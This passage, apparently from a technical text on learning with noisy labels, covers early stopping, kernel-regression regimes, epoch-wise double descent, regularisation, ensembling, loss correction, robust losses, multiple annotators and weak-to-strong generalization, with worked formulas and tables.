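In the least squares formula, some stopping time always beats training to the end. Large image networks do not always follow this pattern, as *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* showed. Fabrizio Boncoraglio and Lenka Zdeborová ran its experiments on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 5,600 were correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,400 were cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". They adjusted the networks' widths to give about 1, 10 or 100 weights per image and trained for 1,500 epochs with squared error, repeating each run about 30 times.

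A network that kept its random starting features and trained only its last layer got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as it fitted the random labels, and so did a trained two-layer network. Larger networks with four or more layers reached their lowest test error only after they had reproduced all 1,400 random labels, and the error hardly rose afterwards. These networks had not quite interpolated, because their outputs had the right sign for every label but the squared error was still falling when training ended.

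Boncoraglio and Zdeborová got the same result with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and training runs of up to 2,000 epochs. The result also held for one of the deep networks when they varied the number of images from 1,536 to 9,216 and used up to 80% random labels.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the test with random labels on 1,400 of the cats and dogs, because cars with random labels might be easy to keep apart from the cats and dogs. About half of these labels were correct by chance, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong. With 10 or 100 weights per image, the deeper networks again did best after reproducing every label. With squared error, some of the deeper networks then got visibly worse, though less so than the shallow networks. With cross-entropy, all the deeper networks stayed close to their best.

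These experiments compare each network with earlier versions of itself, so they don't show that wrong labels are harmless. A network's error can settle at a higher level than it would have reached with correct labels, and that level did vary a lot with the share of random labels. By contrast, the MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes lost most of their accuracy after epoch 5 when 60% or more of the labels were wrong. The difference is probably due in part to the type of network. The tasks also differ, since the MNIST networks had ten classes and mostly wrong labels, while the networks in these experiments had two classes.

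### Three regimes of kernel regression

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel regression to show that training to the end can be optimal. In their model, each input is a random point on a sphere, and its correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. A share $\varepsilon$ of the training labels are random, with either sign equally likely.

When there are many examples and many measurements, the kernel's similarity measure has two parts that matter. The linear part works like least squares and can learn the rule. The individual part raises only the similarity of each training input to itself, so it can fit any label at that input without changing predictions elsewhere. Let $b$ be the strength of the individual part divided by that of the linear part. Along a direction of strength $s$, the share of the least squares weight that the model has learned by time $t$ is

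$$\frac{s}{s+b}\left(1-e^{-(s+b)t}\right)$$

Without the individual part, $b$ is zero and this reduces to the earlier formula. With it, training to the end fits every label, but the linear part learns only a share $s/(s+b)$ of the least squares weight. The individual part fits what the linear part does not, including noise. In Nikolaou's terms, the model stores that noise without expressing it.

The one-direction calculation gives the ideal share, which is $\lambda\beta^2$ divided by $\lambda\beta^2+\sigma^2/n$. In this model the true weights are equally large on average in every direction, so the ideal share becomes

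$$\frac{s}{s+b_c}, \qquad b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

The critical value $b_c$ is 1.45 with 20% random labels and 5.28 with 50%. It is still 0.57 with no random labels, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce yes-or-no labels exactly and the mismatch acts like noise.

Multiplying all predictions by the same positive number doesn't change classification error, so only the proportions between directions matter. The table shows these proportions for a strong direction ($s=4$) and a weak one ($s=0.25$), with 20% random labels.

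| $b$ | Final share, strong direction | Final share, weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 1.45 (critical) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 8.5 |

For every kernel, the ratio starts at 16 and falls during training as the weak direction catches up. The ideal ratio is 5.0, which separates three regimes:

- If $b$ is below the critical value, the ratio passes 5.0 on its way down. The weak directions end up with too much influence and bring in noise, so stopping early helps.
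- If $b$ is above it, the ratio never gets down to 5.0. Test error falls until the end, but the final model is worse than one with a better-chosen kernel.
- If $b$ equals it, the ratio reaches 5.0 exactly when the model fits every label.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that the critical kernel, trained to the end, has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. If there were only two directions, stopping a kernel with a small $b$ at the right time would work equally well, but with many directions, no single stopping time gives all the right proportions. A suitable ridge penalty does, because it adds a constant to $b$.

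Whether stopping early helps depends only on the kernel and the share of random labels, not on the number of examples per measurement. For a kernel with $b = 1.89$, it helps when more than 26% of the labels are random, but the gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot for this kernel are only a few tenths of a percentage point.

They also tested kernels on the photographs of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars. Some kernels did best with early stopping, while others lost little or no accuracy when trained to the end. The kernels that gained little from stopping early were not necessarily the most accurate.

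The theory doesn't explain the deep networks. A kernel's measure of similarity is fixed, whereas a network's changes as it learns, and nobody has shown that training gives deep networks the right balance between shared and individual parts. The theory also doesn't explain why depth and size should help. Existing proofs for networks that learn their features cover only shallow ones and, like those of Han and colleagues, show that fitting the noise eventually does harm. The location of the boundary also depends on the assumption that the rule is unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most, which is unlikely for photographs.

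### Test error that rises and falls again

Early stopping can also miss a later improvement. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises as the network fits wrong labels, and then falls again, much like double descent over model size. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied the epoch-wise form in three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels changed to another class.

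For about the first 100 epochs, the largest network, with six hidden layers, learned only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000 it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell again until training ended at epoch 100,000. The smallest network overfitted and did not recover in a million epochs, while the middle one's test loss neither clearly rose nor fell a second time. All three fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well by the end, so fitting the labels is not enough to make the test loss recover.

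Kubo and colleagues also compared the networks' internal signals for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In the two larger networks, these signals grew far apart in the later layers. When the largest network's test loss began to fall again, one unit in its second layer became far more active than the others. They suggest that this unit compresses the shared patterns into a small part of the network and leaves the rest free to fit wrong labels. The evidence for this is weak, because the other two networks developed similar units late in training without a second fall in test loss.

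Different learning speeds can produce the same curve without any such mechanism. Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Yilmaz, cited by Kubo and colleagues, propose that parts of a network learn at different speeds, each with its own bias-variance trade-off, and that the curves add up. To see how this works in the least squares formula, suppose $\sigma^2/n$ is 1, a fast direction has $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda\beta^2 = 1$, and a slow one has $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda\beta^2 = 3$.

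| Training time | Error, fast direction | Error, slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.96 | 3.96 |
| 1,386 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| No stopping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The total error rises while the model fits noise in the fast direction, then falls as the model learns the slow direction. Without noise, both errors would only fall.

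In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that epoch-wise double descent also disappeared from their network when they removed the label noise. They examined the last layer separately from the layers that produce its features. With the noise present, a new last layer trained on the same features predicted correct labels better than the network did, so the network was not making full use of its features. The features became worse at separating the classes while test accuracy fell. During the recovery, wrong labels dominated the changes to the last layer. Chou and colleagues see the whole pattern as a product of an unusual training recipe, but their measurements explain the fall in accuracy better than the recovery.

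A rule that stops training after ten epochs without improvement would probably have ended training of Kubo and colleagues' largest network thousands of epochs before its test loss began to recover. Toner and Storkey list double descent among the limitations of their method. Waiting for a recovery is also risky, because the smallest network never recovered and a practitioner cannot tell in advance whether theirs will.

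## How the remedies trade bias against variance

Early stopping and weight penalties lower variance but add some bias. Correcting the loss for known error rates removes bias but raises variance. Averaging several models lowers variance without adding bias, but it takes more computation.

### Weight penalties

A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squared size of the weights. In the least squares model with one direction of strength $\lambda$, a penalty of strength $\mu$ shrinks the final weight to

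$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight without a penalty. The squared error, without the noise floor, is then

$$\underbrace{\lambda\beta^2\left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

This is lowest when $\mu = \sigma^2/(n\beta^2)$, so noisier labels need a stronger penalty. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$ and $\sigma^2/n = 0.25$, the best penalty keeps 80% of the weight and gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, the same as the best stopping time did. The best penalty does not depend on $\lambda$, which is why one ridge penalty suited every direction in the kernel model, while no single stopping time did.

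*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compares the ordinary penalty with one that pushes weight matrices towards low rank, which limits how many independent directions they can use. On MNIST with 60% of labels wrong, the low-rank penalty gave 17.78 points higher accuracy on clean test images, and the network memorised fewer wrong labels. On BERT, a language model, the gain over a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights was at most 4.59 points. Both comparisons use the model at the end of training, so the gains could be smaller with early stopping.

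### Limits on memorisation

Another approach is to penalise memorisation directly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gives every ImageNet training image a second label, drawn at random from 100,000 possible labels. An extra output layer learns to predict this label from the network's last features. The random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images. After ordinary training, it predicted about 70% of them correctly. The penalty changes the features so that the layer fails to predict the random labels.

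On ImageNet with 10% of the training labels made wrong, the memorisation penalty made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels, while accuracy on the intact training labels stayed high. Test accuracy improved substantially. Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, improved test accuracy by similar amounts. Weight decay could bring the share of wrong labels the network fitted close to zero. On the original ImageNet labels, the memorisation penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%.

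The penalty can reduce accuracy when a dataset has few examples per class. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell even with weak penalties. Part of the drop is probably because some test photographs nearly duplicate training ones, so memorising the training copy gives the right answer. On small subsets of ImageNet the penalty did not help, although networks memorise more there. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the network could no longer recognise classes with only a few training images.

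Becker and colleagues suggest that an unusual but correctly labelled image may be the only training example that helps a network classify similar test images. A network that cannot memorise it makes the same mistake on those images whichever training set it gets, and that mistake counts as bias.

### Averaging several models

Suppose $m$ models make predictions for the same input, and their average is the final prediction. Let $A$ be the expected squared error of one model, and $C$ the expected product of two different models' errors. Squaring the average of $m$ errors gives $m$ terms of the first kind and $m(m-1)$ of the second, so the expected squared error is

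$$\frac{mA + m(m-1)C}{m^2} = C + \frac{A-C}{m}$$

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) use this formula for models that share a training set but start from different random features. The term $C$ then contains the squared bias and any error that the shared data causes in all the models, including some of the error from wrong labels. If $A$ is 0.16 and $C$ is 0.10, averaging ten models lowers the error to 0.106, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.10. If the squared bias were 0.02 and every model had its own training set of the same size, averaging ten models would lower the error to 0.034.

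Averaging models reduces the effect of label noise only to the extent that the noise affects them differently. If ten networks all memorise the same wrong label, their average will be wrong too. Near the interpolation threshold, the same noisy labels have very different effects on models with different random features. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) reports that averaging ten such models suppressed the peaks in the variance from label noise and from random starting values. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) finds that the peak comes from variance terms in which the sampled data and the starting values interact. Averaging over starting values can therefore remove it, and so can bagging, which trains each model on a different resampling of the data.

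In regression, *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) reports that an ensemble trained on noisy labels had lower variance than a single network and was more accurate for most parameter values. Yang, Miao and Bordelon measured the effect of ensembling in language models that made many passes over the same 100 million tokens (pieces of words) of web text. With the same training computation, an average of four models had a cross-entropy 0.16 lower per token than a single model of twice the width. Web text has no wrong labels in the ordinary sense, but the next word is uncertain, and a model can memorise the word that happened to come next.

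Averaging also moved the best stopping time later, because it removes part of the variance that builds up in long training. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) found that averaging reduced the memorisation of mislabelled images and delayed harmful overfitting on CIFAR-10 with the worst of its human labels, about 40% of them wrong. The best epoch for a single model is therefore not always the best epoch for averaging. Choosing the epoch by the accuracy of the averaged models was better than choosing it by the accuracy of single models, except in some cases with clean labels, and it often more than doubled the gain from averaging.

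Averaging cannot correct a wrong main prediction, because a large enough vote returns that same prediction. It only makes the wrong answer more consistent for the wolves that most annotators call dogs, as voting among neighbours did.

### Reversing the noise in the loss

Backward correction removes the bias that wrong labels cause if the error rates are known. Patrini and colleagues multiply the vector of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of the transition matrix. The average of the corrected loss over the recorded labels then equals the ordinary loss on the correct label.

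For two classes and symmetric noise at rate $\delta$, the corrected loss gives a weight $a$ to the loss for the recorded label and a weight $b$ to the loss for the other label. Write $\ell$ for the loss against the correct label and $\ell'$ for the loss against the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\delta$, so the expected corrected loss is

$$(1-\delta)(a\ell + b\ell') + \delta(a\ell' + b\ell) = \big[(1-\delta)a + \delta b\big]\,\ell + \big[(1-\delta)b + \delta a\big]\,\ell'$$

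This equals $\ell$ if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, which requires

$$a = \frac{1-\delta}{1-2\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{-\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

At 20% noise the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and at 40% they are 3 and −2. The corrected loss takes one value when the recorded label is right and another when it is wrong. These values differ by $(\ell'-\ell)/(1-2\delta)$, so the variance of the corrected loss is

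$$\frac{\delta(1-\delta)}{(1-2\delta)^2}\,(\ell'-\ell)^2$$

The table applies this to a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, so $\ell = 0.22$ and $\ell' = 1.61$.

| Noise | Weights | Corrected loss, right label | Corrected loss, wrong label | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 and −0.33 | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 3 and −2 | −2.55 | 4.38 | 0.22 | 11.5 |

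The corrected loss is right on average at both noise rates, but its variance is 2.8 times that of the uncorrected loss at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. In Angluin and Laird's result, the sufficient number of examples grows by the same factors.

The error rates can differ between the classes. For the clerk who files a fifth of all letters as memos, a formula in *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) counts a document filed as a letter 1.25 times as a letter and −0.25 times as a memo, and a document filed as a memo once as a memo. The negative weight cancels the effect of the letters misfiled as memos.

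Negative weights also mean that the corrected loss has no lower bound. At 40% noise, a network that gives every recorded label a probability of 0.99 has a corrected training loss of −9.2 per example, and the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Minimising it on a finite training set therefore encourages memorisation even more than minimising ordinary cross-entropy does. Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis for this reason.

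Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the transition matrix with the identity matrix, which represents no noise, before inverting it. With equal shares of each, data with 40% noise gets the correction weights for 20% noise, which are 1.33 and −0.33. The variance falls to a ninth of its value under full correction, but most of the bias returns, because the expected loss is the same as that of uncorrected training with 33% of labels wrong.

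### Forward correction

Forward correction needs no inverse. It multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by the transposed transition matrix, which turns them into predictions of the recorded labels, and then applies the usual loss:

$$-\log\big[T^{\top} q\big]_{\tilde y}$$

With unlimited data, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when $T^{\top}q$ equals the noisy conditional, so $q$ equals the clean conditional. Patrini and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction. Forward correction ensures only that the best predictor is the same as with clean labels, whereas backward correction also gives every predictor the same expected loss as clean labels would. Forward correction nevertheless did better in their experiments.

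Forward correction weakens the pull of wrong labels. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, the recorded label is "dog", and the noise rate is 20%. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for "dog" up with a force of 0.9. Forward correction first works out how likely "dog" is to be correct, given the network's own prediction and the recorded label, which is

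$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8 + 0.9\times 0.2} = 0.31$$

The push is then 0.31 − 0.1 = 0.21, still towards "dog". For a single photograph, the corrected loss is lowest when the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1.

Feng and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving the method the exact matrix. Accuracy rose to a peak, then fell back to the level of a network trained without correction. The correction had removed the bias, so they attribute the fall to the finite training set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, also found a late decline with a known matrix. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, forward correction ended at 68.4% accuracy after 200 epochs and reached 72.0% with early stopping. Their own method adds a push towards another class when the corrected model gives that class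 a clearly higher probability than the recorded one. It reached 75.4% without early stopping.

A method that removes bias can thus work better when combined with one that limits variance. Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with mixup and with image features that a network had learned without labels. They either froze these features and trained only a linear classifier on top, or trained the features as well. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

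| Training | 20% noise | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| Forward, adjustable features | **95.6** | **88.8** | 78.5 | 68.5 |
| Forward, frozen features | 88.1 | 87.3 | **85.6** | **82.5** |

The linear classifier has too few weights to memorise many labels, so noise hardly affects it, but it cannot improve features that suit the task badly. That bias lowers accuracy by 7.5 points at 20% noise, while the lower variance raises it by 14 points at 90% noise. On Clothing1M, a dataset of shopping photographs with real label errors, frozen features reached 61.9%, plain cross-entropy 69.0%, and adjustable features 72.2%.

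### When the transition matrix is wrong

In practice the error rates are unknown, and Patrini and colleagues found that estimating them was the bottleneck. Their estimator looks for an example that certainly belongs to each class. For "cat", it takes the image to which a network trained on the noisy labels gives the highest probability of being labeled a cat. The network's class probabilities for that image become the cat row of the matrix of error rates. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that one bad probability estimate can therefore spoil a large part of the matrix.

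Their alternative selects a group of examples that are very likely to carry a given label, then counts the labels within the group. They prove an upper bound on the error with a bias term and a variance term. A larger group gives more labels to count, but it also contains more examples of other classes. The bias term is multiplied by

$$\frac{2}{T_{jj} - \max_{i\neq j} T_{ij}}$$

where the denominator compares how often annotators record class $j$ correctly with how often they record another class as $j$. For two classes with symmetric noise, the factor is 3.3 at 20% noise and 10 at 40%, so the matrix is hardest to estimate when the correction depends on it most.

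Even a pure group gives an imprecise estimate of the noise rate. If the true rate is 40% and the group has 100 examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An error of that size affects backward correction as follows.

| Estimated noise | Backward weights | Expected corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.17 and −1.17 | $0.83\,\ell + 0.17\,\ell'$ |
| 40% (true) | 3 and −2 | $\ell$ |
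| 45% | 5.5 and −4.5 | $1.5\,\ell - 0.5\,\ell'$ |

With backward correction, a noise-rate estimate that is 5 points too low leaves as much bias as training on a dataset with 17% wrong labels. An estimate that is 5 points too high makes even the expected loss unbounded below, so more data does not help. Forward correction is less sensitive to the same errors. When the correct class is certain, the best prediction under forward correction gives that class a probability of 0.83 with the low estimate and 1 with the high one.

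### Robust losses

Robust losses need no transition matrix. They lower variance by reducing the influence of examples whose recorded label has a low predicted probability $q$. The simplest is $1-q$, which is half the mean absolute error. Generalized Cross Entropy, $(1-q^r)/r$, is a common compromise between this loss and cross-entropy. It equals $1-q$ when $r=1$ and approaches cross-entropy as $r$ falls to 0. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the recorded label.

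| Probability of recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalized Cross Entropy, $r=0.7$ | $1-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Once the network has learned what cats look like, a cat labelled "dog" has little effect on training with $1-q$, but so does a correctly labelled cat that looks unusual. At the start of training on 100 classes, every label has a probability of about 0.01, so right and wrong labels both push the network about 100 times more weakly than with cross-entropy. This is why mean absolute error is hard to train with and tends to underfit. The network keeps missing classes or unusual examples that it would have learned with cross-entropy, which adds bias.

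Minimizing the loss $1-q$ also doesn't recover how often annotators choose each class. The expected loss is $1-\sum_k \tilde p_k q_k$, so the best prediction puts all its probability on the most common label. If a photograph certainly shows a cat but only 80% of annotators call it one, this removes the underconfidence that cross-entropy would cause. But the model also becomes certain of a frog when the image is 60% likely to show a frog and 40% likely to show a toad, and certain of a dog when most annotators call a wolf a dog.

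Networks train faster with intermediate losses, but they memorise more. Hu and Ma trained networks on CIFAR-100 with Generalized Cross Entropy and another robust loss under five kinds of label noise. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell in several of the settings. If each image has a single label, all of these losses are still lowest when the network fits that label exactly, so robustness only slows the fitting. Hu and Ma's own loss also compares the recorded class with each other class in turn. Adding this comparison improved accuracy on human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

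### Should training penalise the variance of the loss?

The variance of a model's losses across training examples measures how unevenly the model fits them. This is different from the variance between models trained on different datasets. Researchers disagree about whether training on noisy labels should lower or raise the variance of the losses.

The argument for lowering the variance of the loss is that it makes the training loss a more precise estimate of the expected loss. With $n$ examples and a variance of $V$ between their losses, the standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$. Suppose two models have average losses of 0.50 and 0.52 on 400 examples, with variances of 4 and 0.04. The standard errors are then 0.1 and 0.01, so the first model's small lead could easily be luck. The argument seems particularly strong for corrected losses, which have high variance. Wei and colleagues also count lower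 variance as an advantage when comparing ways of using several labels.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses for Learning with Label Noise?*, argue for raising it. They subtract $\alpha$ times the variance from the average loss, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Differentiating this objective shows that it multiplies the gradient of an example with loss $\ell_i$ by

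$$1 + 2\alpha\,(\bar\ell - \ell_i)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.22 gets a weight of 1.06 and one with a loss of 4.6 gets a weight of 0.18. Penalising the variance equally strongly would give weights of 0.94 and 1.82. Early in training, the largest losses tend to belong to wrong labels, so penalising the variance makes the network fit those labels faster.

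Lin and colleagues compared penalising the variance with encouraging it, using forward correction with a known transition matrix and 20% symmetric noise. The average loss on correctly labelled images was almost the same either way. Penalising the variance made the loss on mislabelled images fall quickly, while encouraging it kept that loss high. Encouraging the variance also improved test accuracy, both in this experiment and in combination with other methods.

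In the statistical argument for a variance penalty, success means low loss on the recorded labels, but the aim is to predict the correct ones. If 20% of labels are wrong, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on the correctly labelled examples and 4.6 on the mislabelled ones, so its loss has a variance of 3.4. A model that has memorised every label has almost no variance in its training loss, and a model that always answers 0.5 has none. A variance penalty therefore favours both of these over the better model. If all the labels were correct, the large losses would mark mistakes worth fixing, and this objection would not apply.

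Encouraging variance lowers the weight of correct but difficult examples, as robust losses do, and if $\alpha$ is too large, some weights become negative. It also depends on timing, because a wrong label the network has already memorised has a small loss and so gets a higher weight.

### Several labels for each example

When several annotators label each example, a practitioner can merge their answers by majority vote or keep them separate and average the loss over them. With cross-entropy, averaging the loss is the same as training on the share of votes for each class. If two annotators say "cat" and one says "dog", the target is 0.67 for cat and 0.33 for dog, whereas majority vote would make it "cat".

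Merging lowers the bias of the target because a majority vote is right more often than a single annotator. With three labels and 20% noise, the target for the correct class averages 0.90 with merging and 0.80 without it. But merging discards how close the vote was, so with few labels the merged target varies more than the unmerged one. For two classes, the table gives the expected squared difference between the target for the correct class and 1.

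| Labels per example | 20% noise, separate | 20% noise, merged | 40% noise, separate | 40% noise, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | **0.093** | 0.104 | **0.240** | 0.352 |
| 9 | 0.058 | **0.020** | **0.187** | 0.267 |
| 25 | 0.046 | **<0.001** | 0.170 | **0.154** |

Keeping labels separate is better when each example has few labels or the labels are very noisy. Wei and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing upper bounds on the trained model's error, and their experiments on artificial and real noise support it. For the ordinary loss, the condition they derive for keeping labels separate also depends on the number of examples, and more examples favour merging. The table suggests that this is because a model that averages over many similar examples removes most of the variance, and the merged target has less bias at both noise rates.

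With a backward-corrected loss, neither merging the labels nor keeping them separate introduces bias, so only the variance matters. With three labels per example at 40% noise, the variance is 2.0 times the squared gap between the two classes' losses if the labels stay separate and 2.6 times if they are merged. At 20% noise, the two variances are nearly equal with three labels, and merging gives the lower variance with five.

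More labels per example also reduce the collapse that follows memorisation. Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten and used forward correction with the exact noise transition matrix. Accuracy rose steadily towards that of an ideal method that trains only on the correctly labelled examples, and the predicted probabilities were much better calibrated.

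The choice between merging labels and modelling them all also depends on whether the model can represent the label probabilities. Cheng and Duchi note that modelling all the raw labels uses the data most efficiently if the model can represent these probabilities, but merging is safer if it cannot. They also prove a result for ranking, where each annotator compares two of at least three items and the goal is to put all the items in order. No convex loss that takes one comparison at a time is guaranteed to lead to the right order, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. A simple regression on the combined results does lead to the right order if each input has at least as many comparisons as there are items.

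Because most datasets have only one label per example, Cheng and Duchi also consider merging each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. This cleans the data without new annotators but introduces the same bias as nearest-neighbour prediction.

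## Systematic label errors and labels from a weaker model

Averaging over several labels, neighbours or models helps only if their mistakes differ. Labels written by a weaker model often repeat the same mistake on similar inputs.

### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose a training set has 100 similar photographs of tabby cats, and each has a 30% chance of being labeled "dog", independently of the others. It also has 100 photographs of hairless cats, which annotators always mistake for dogs. The table compares the correct label with the prediction of a model that averages the labels within each group.

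| Group | Photographs | Squared bias | Variance | Chance of answering "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbies | 100 | 0.09 | 0.0021 | below 0.0001 |
| Tabbies | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
| Hairless cats | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hairless cats | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the tabbies, more photographs remove the variance. The squared bias of 0.09 remains, but it only makes the model underconfident. For the hairless cats, the whole error is bias, and the model answers wrongly however many photographs it is trained on.

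The two cases can have the same error rate. If 30% of cats are hairless, and annotators label those as dogs and the rest correctly, 30% of cats are mislabeled, the same share as among the tabbies. A model that cannot tell hairless cats from others gives every cat a 70% probability of being a cat, so it classifies them all correctly. A model that can tell them apart learns to classify the hairless ones as dogs.

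A repeated mistake counts as bias only if it would recur in a new training set. Suppose one randomly chosen annotator labels each training set, and 30% of annotators confuse hairless cats with dogs. All 100 hairless cats in a set then get the same label, which is "dog" in 30% of training sets. The variance of that label across training sets is 0.21 no matter how many photographs the annotator labels, and only labels from more annotators can reduce it.

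*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same problem in datasets compiled from scientific papers. If several papers report a quantity and a scanning error affects the value from one figure, the correct values outnumber the wrong one. But the same misreading may occur in every paper that uses a certain unit convention, or a wrong value may spread through citations. Once such errors outnumber the correct values, no purely statistical method can identify them. Finding them requires knowledge of the physics or of where each value came from.

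Some papers use "systematic" more loosely. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) applies it to errors that give all the mislabelled examples of a class the same wrong label, as pair-flip noise does. As with the wolves, such errors do most of their harm once a wrong label becomes the most common. *Iterative Label Improvement* (2020) trained a network on handwritten fours, some labelled "7". When fewer than half of these labels were wrong, the network was more accurate on fours than the labels were. Above half, its accuracy on fours dropped to almost zero. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) also found that concentrating errors on particular classes did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was as likely as the correct one.

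### A weak teacher and a strong student

A model that labels data for another model is like a single annotator who labels everything. Its mistakes follow from what it has learned, so it tends to repeat them on similar inputs. Retraining it on different data would change the mistakes caused by its variance but not those caused by its bias.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied training on a weaker model's labels as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model, the teacher, on correct labels, which means they continued its training on a particular task. The teacher then labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4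 family, then OpenAI's most advanced, and the computation used to train them spanned seven orders of magnitude.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{model trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches a model trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on ImageNet, the teacher had an accuracy of 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the model trained on correct labels 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

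Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's performance and that of the same student model trained on correct labels. Students recovered anywhere from almost none to over 40% of the gap on chess puzzles, and usually about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

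Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer helped on the language tasks. This amounts to training the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and its own answer. If the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "true", an equal mixture gives "true" a target of 0.65, so the student keeps its answer. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the extra term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

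### When the student copies its teacher

With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, ordinary training would reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell within the first epoch, before it had seen any example twice. Stopping training at the peak, which can only be identified with correct labels, raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the chatbot task. The research group EleutherAI notes in a blog post that copying a teacher's flaws is different from overfitting to individual examples. The student learns a pattern in the mistakes and applies it to new inputs.

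A student copies more of the mistakes in its labels when it can predict them more easily. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on features from one language model. When the teacher used some of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, the student improved little on the teacher. When they instead flipped labels at random, with the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

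In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to the text of every question. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra confidence term. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to future models, which could be very good at predicting human mistakes.

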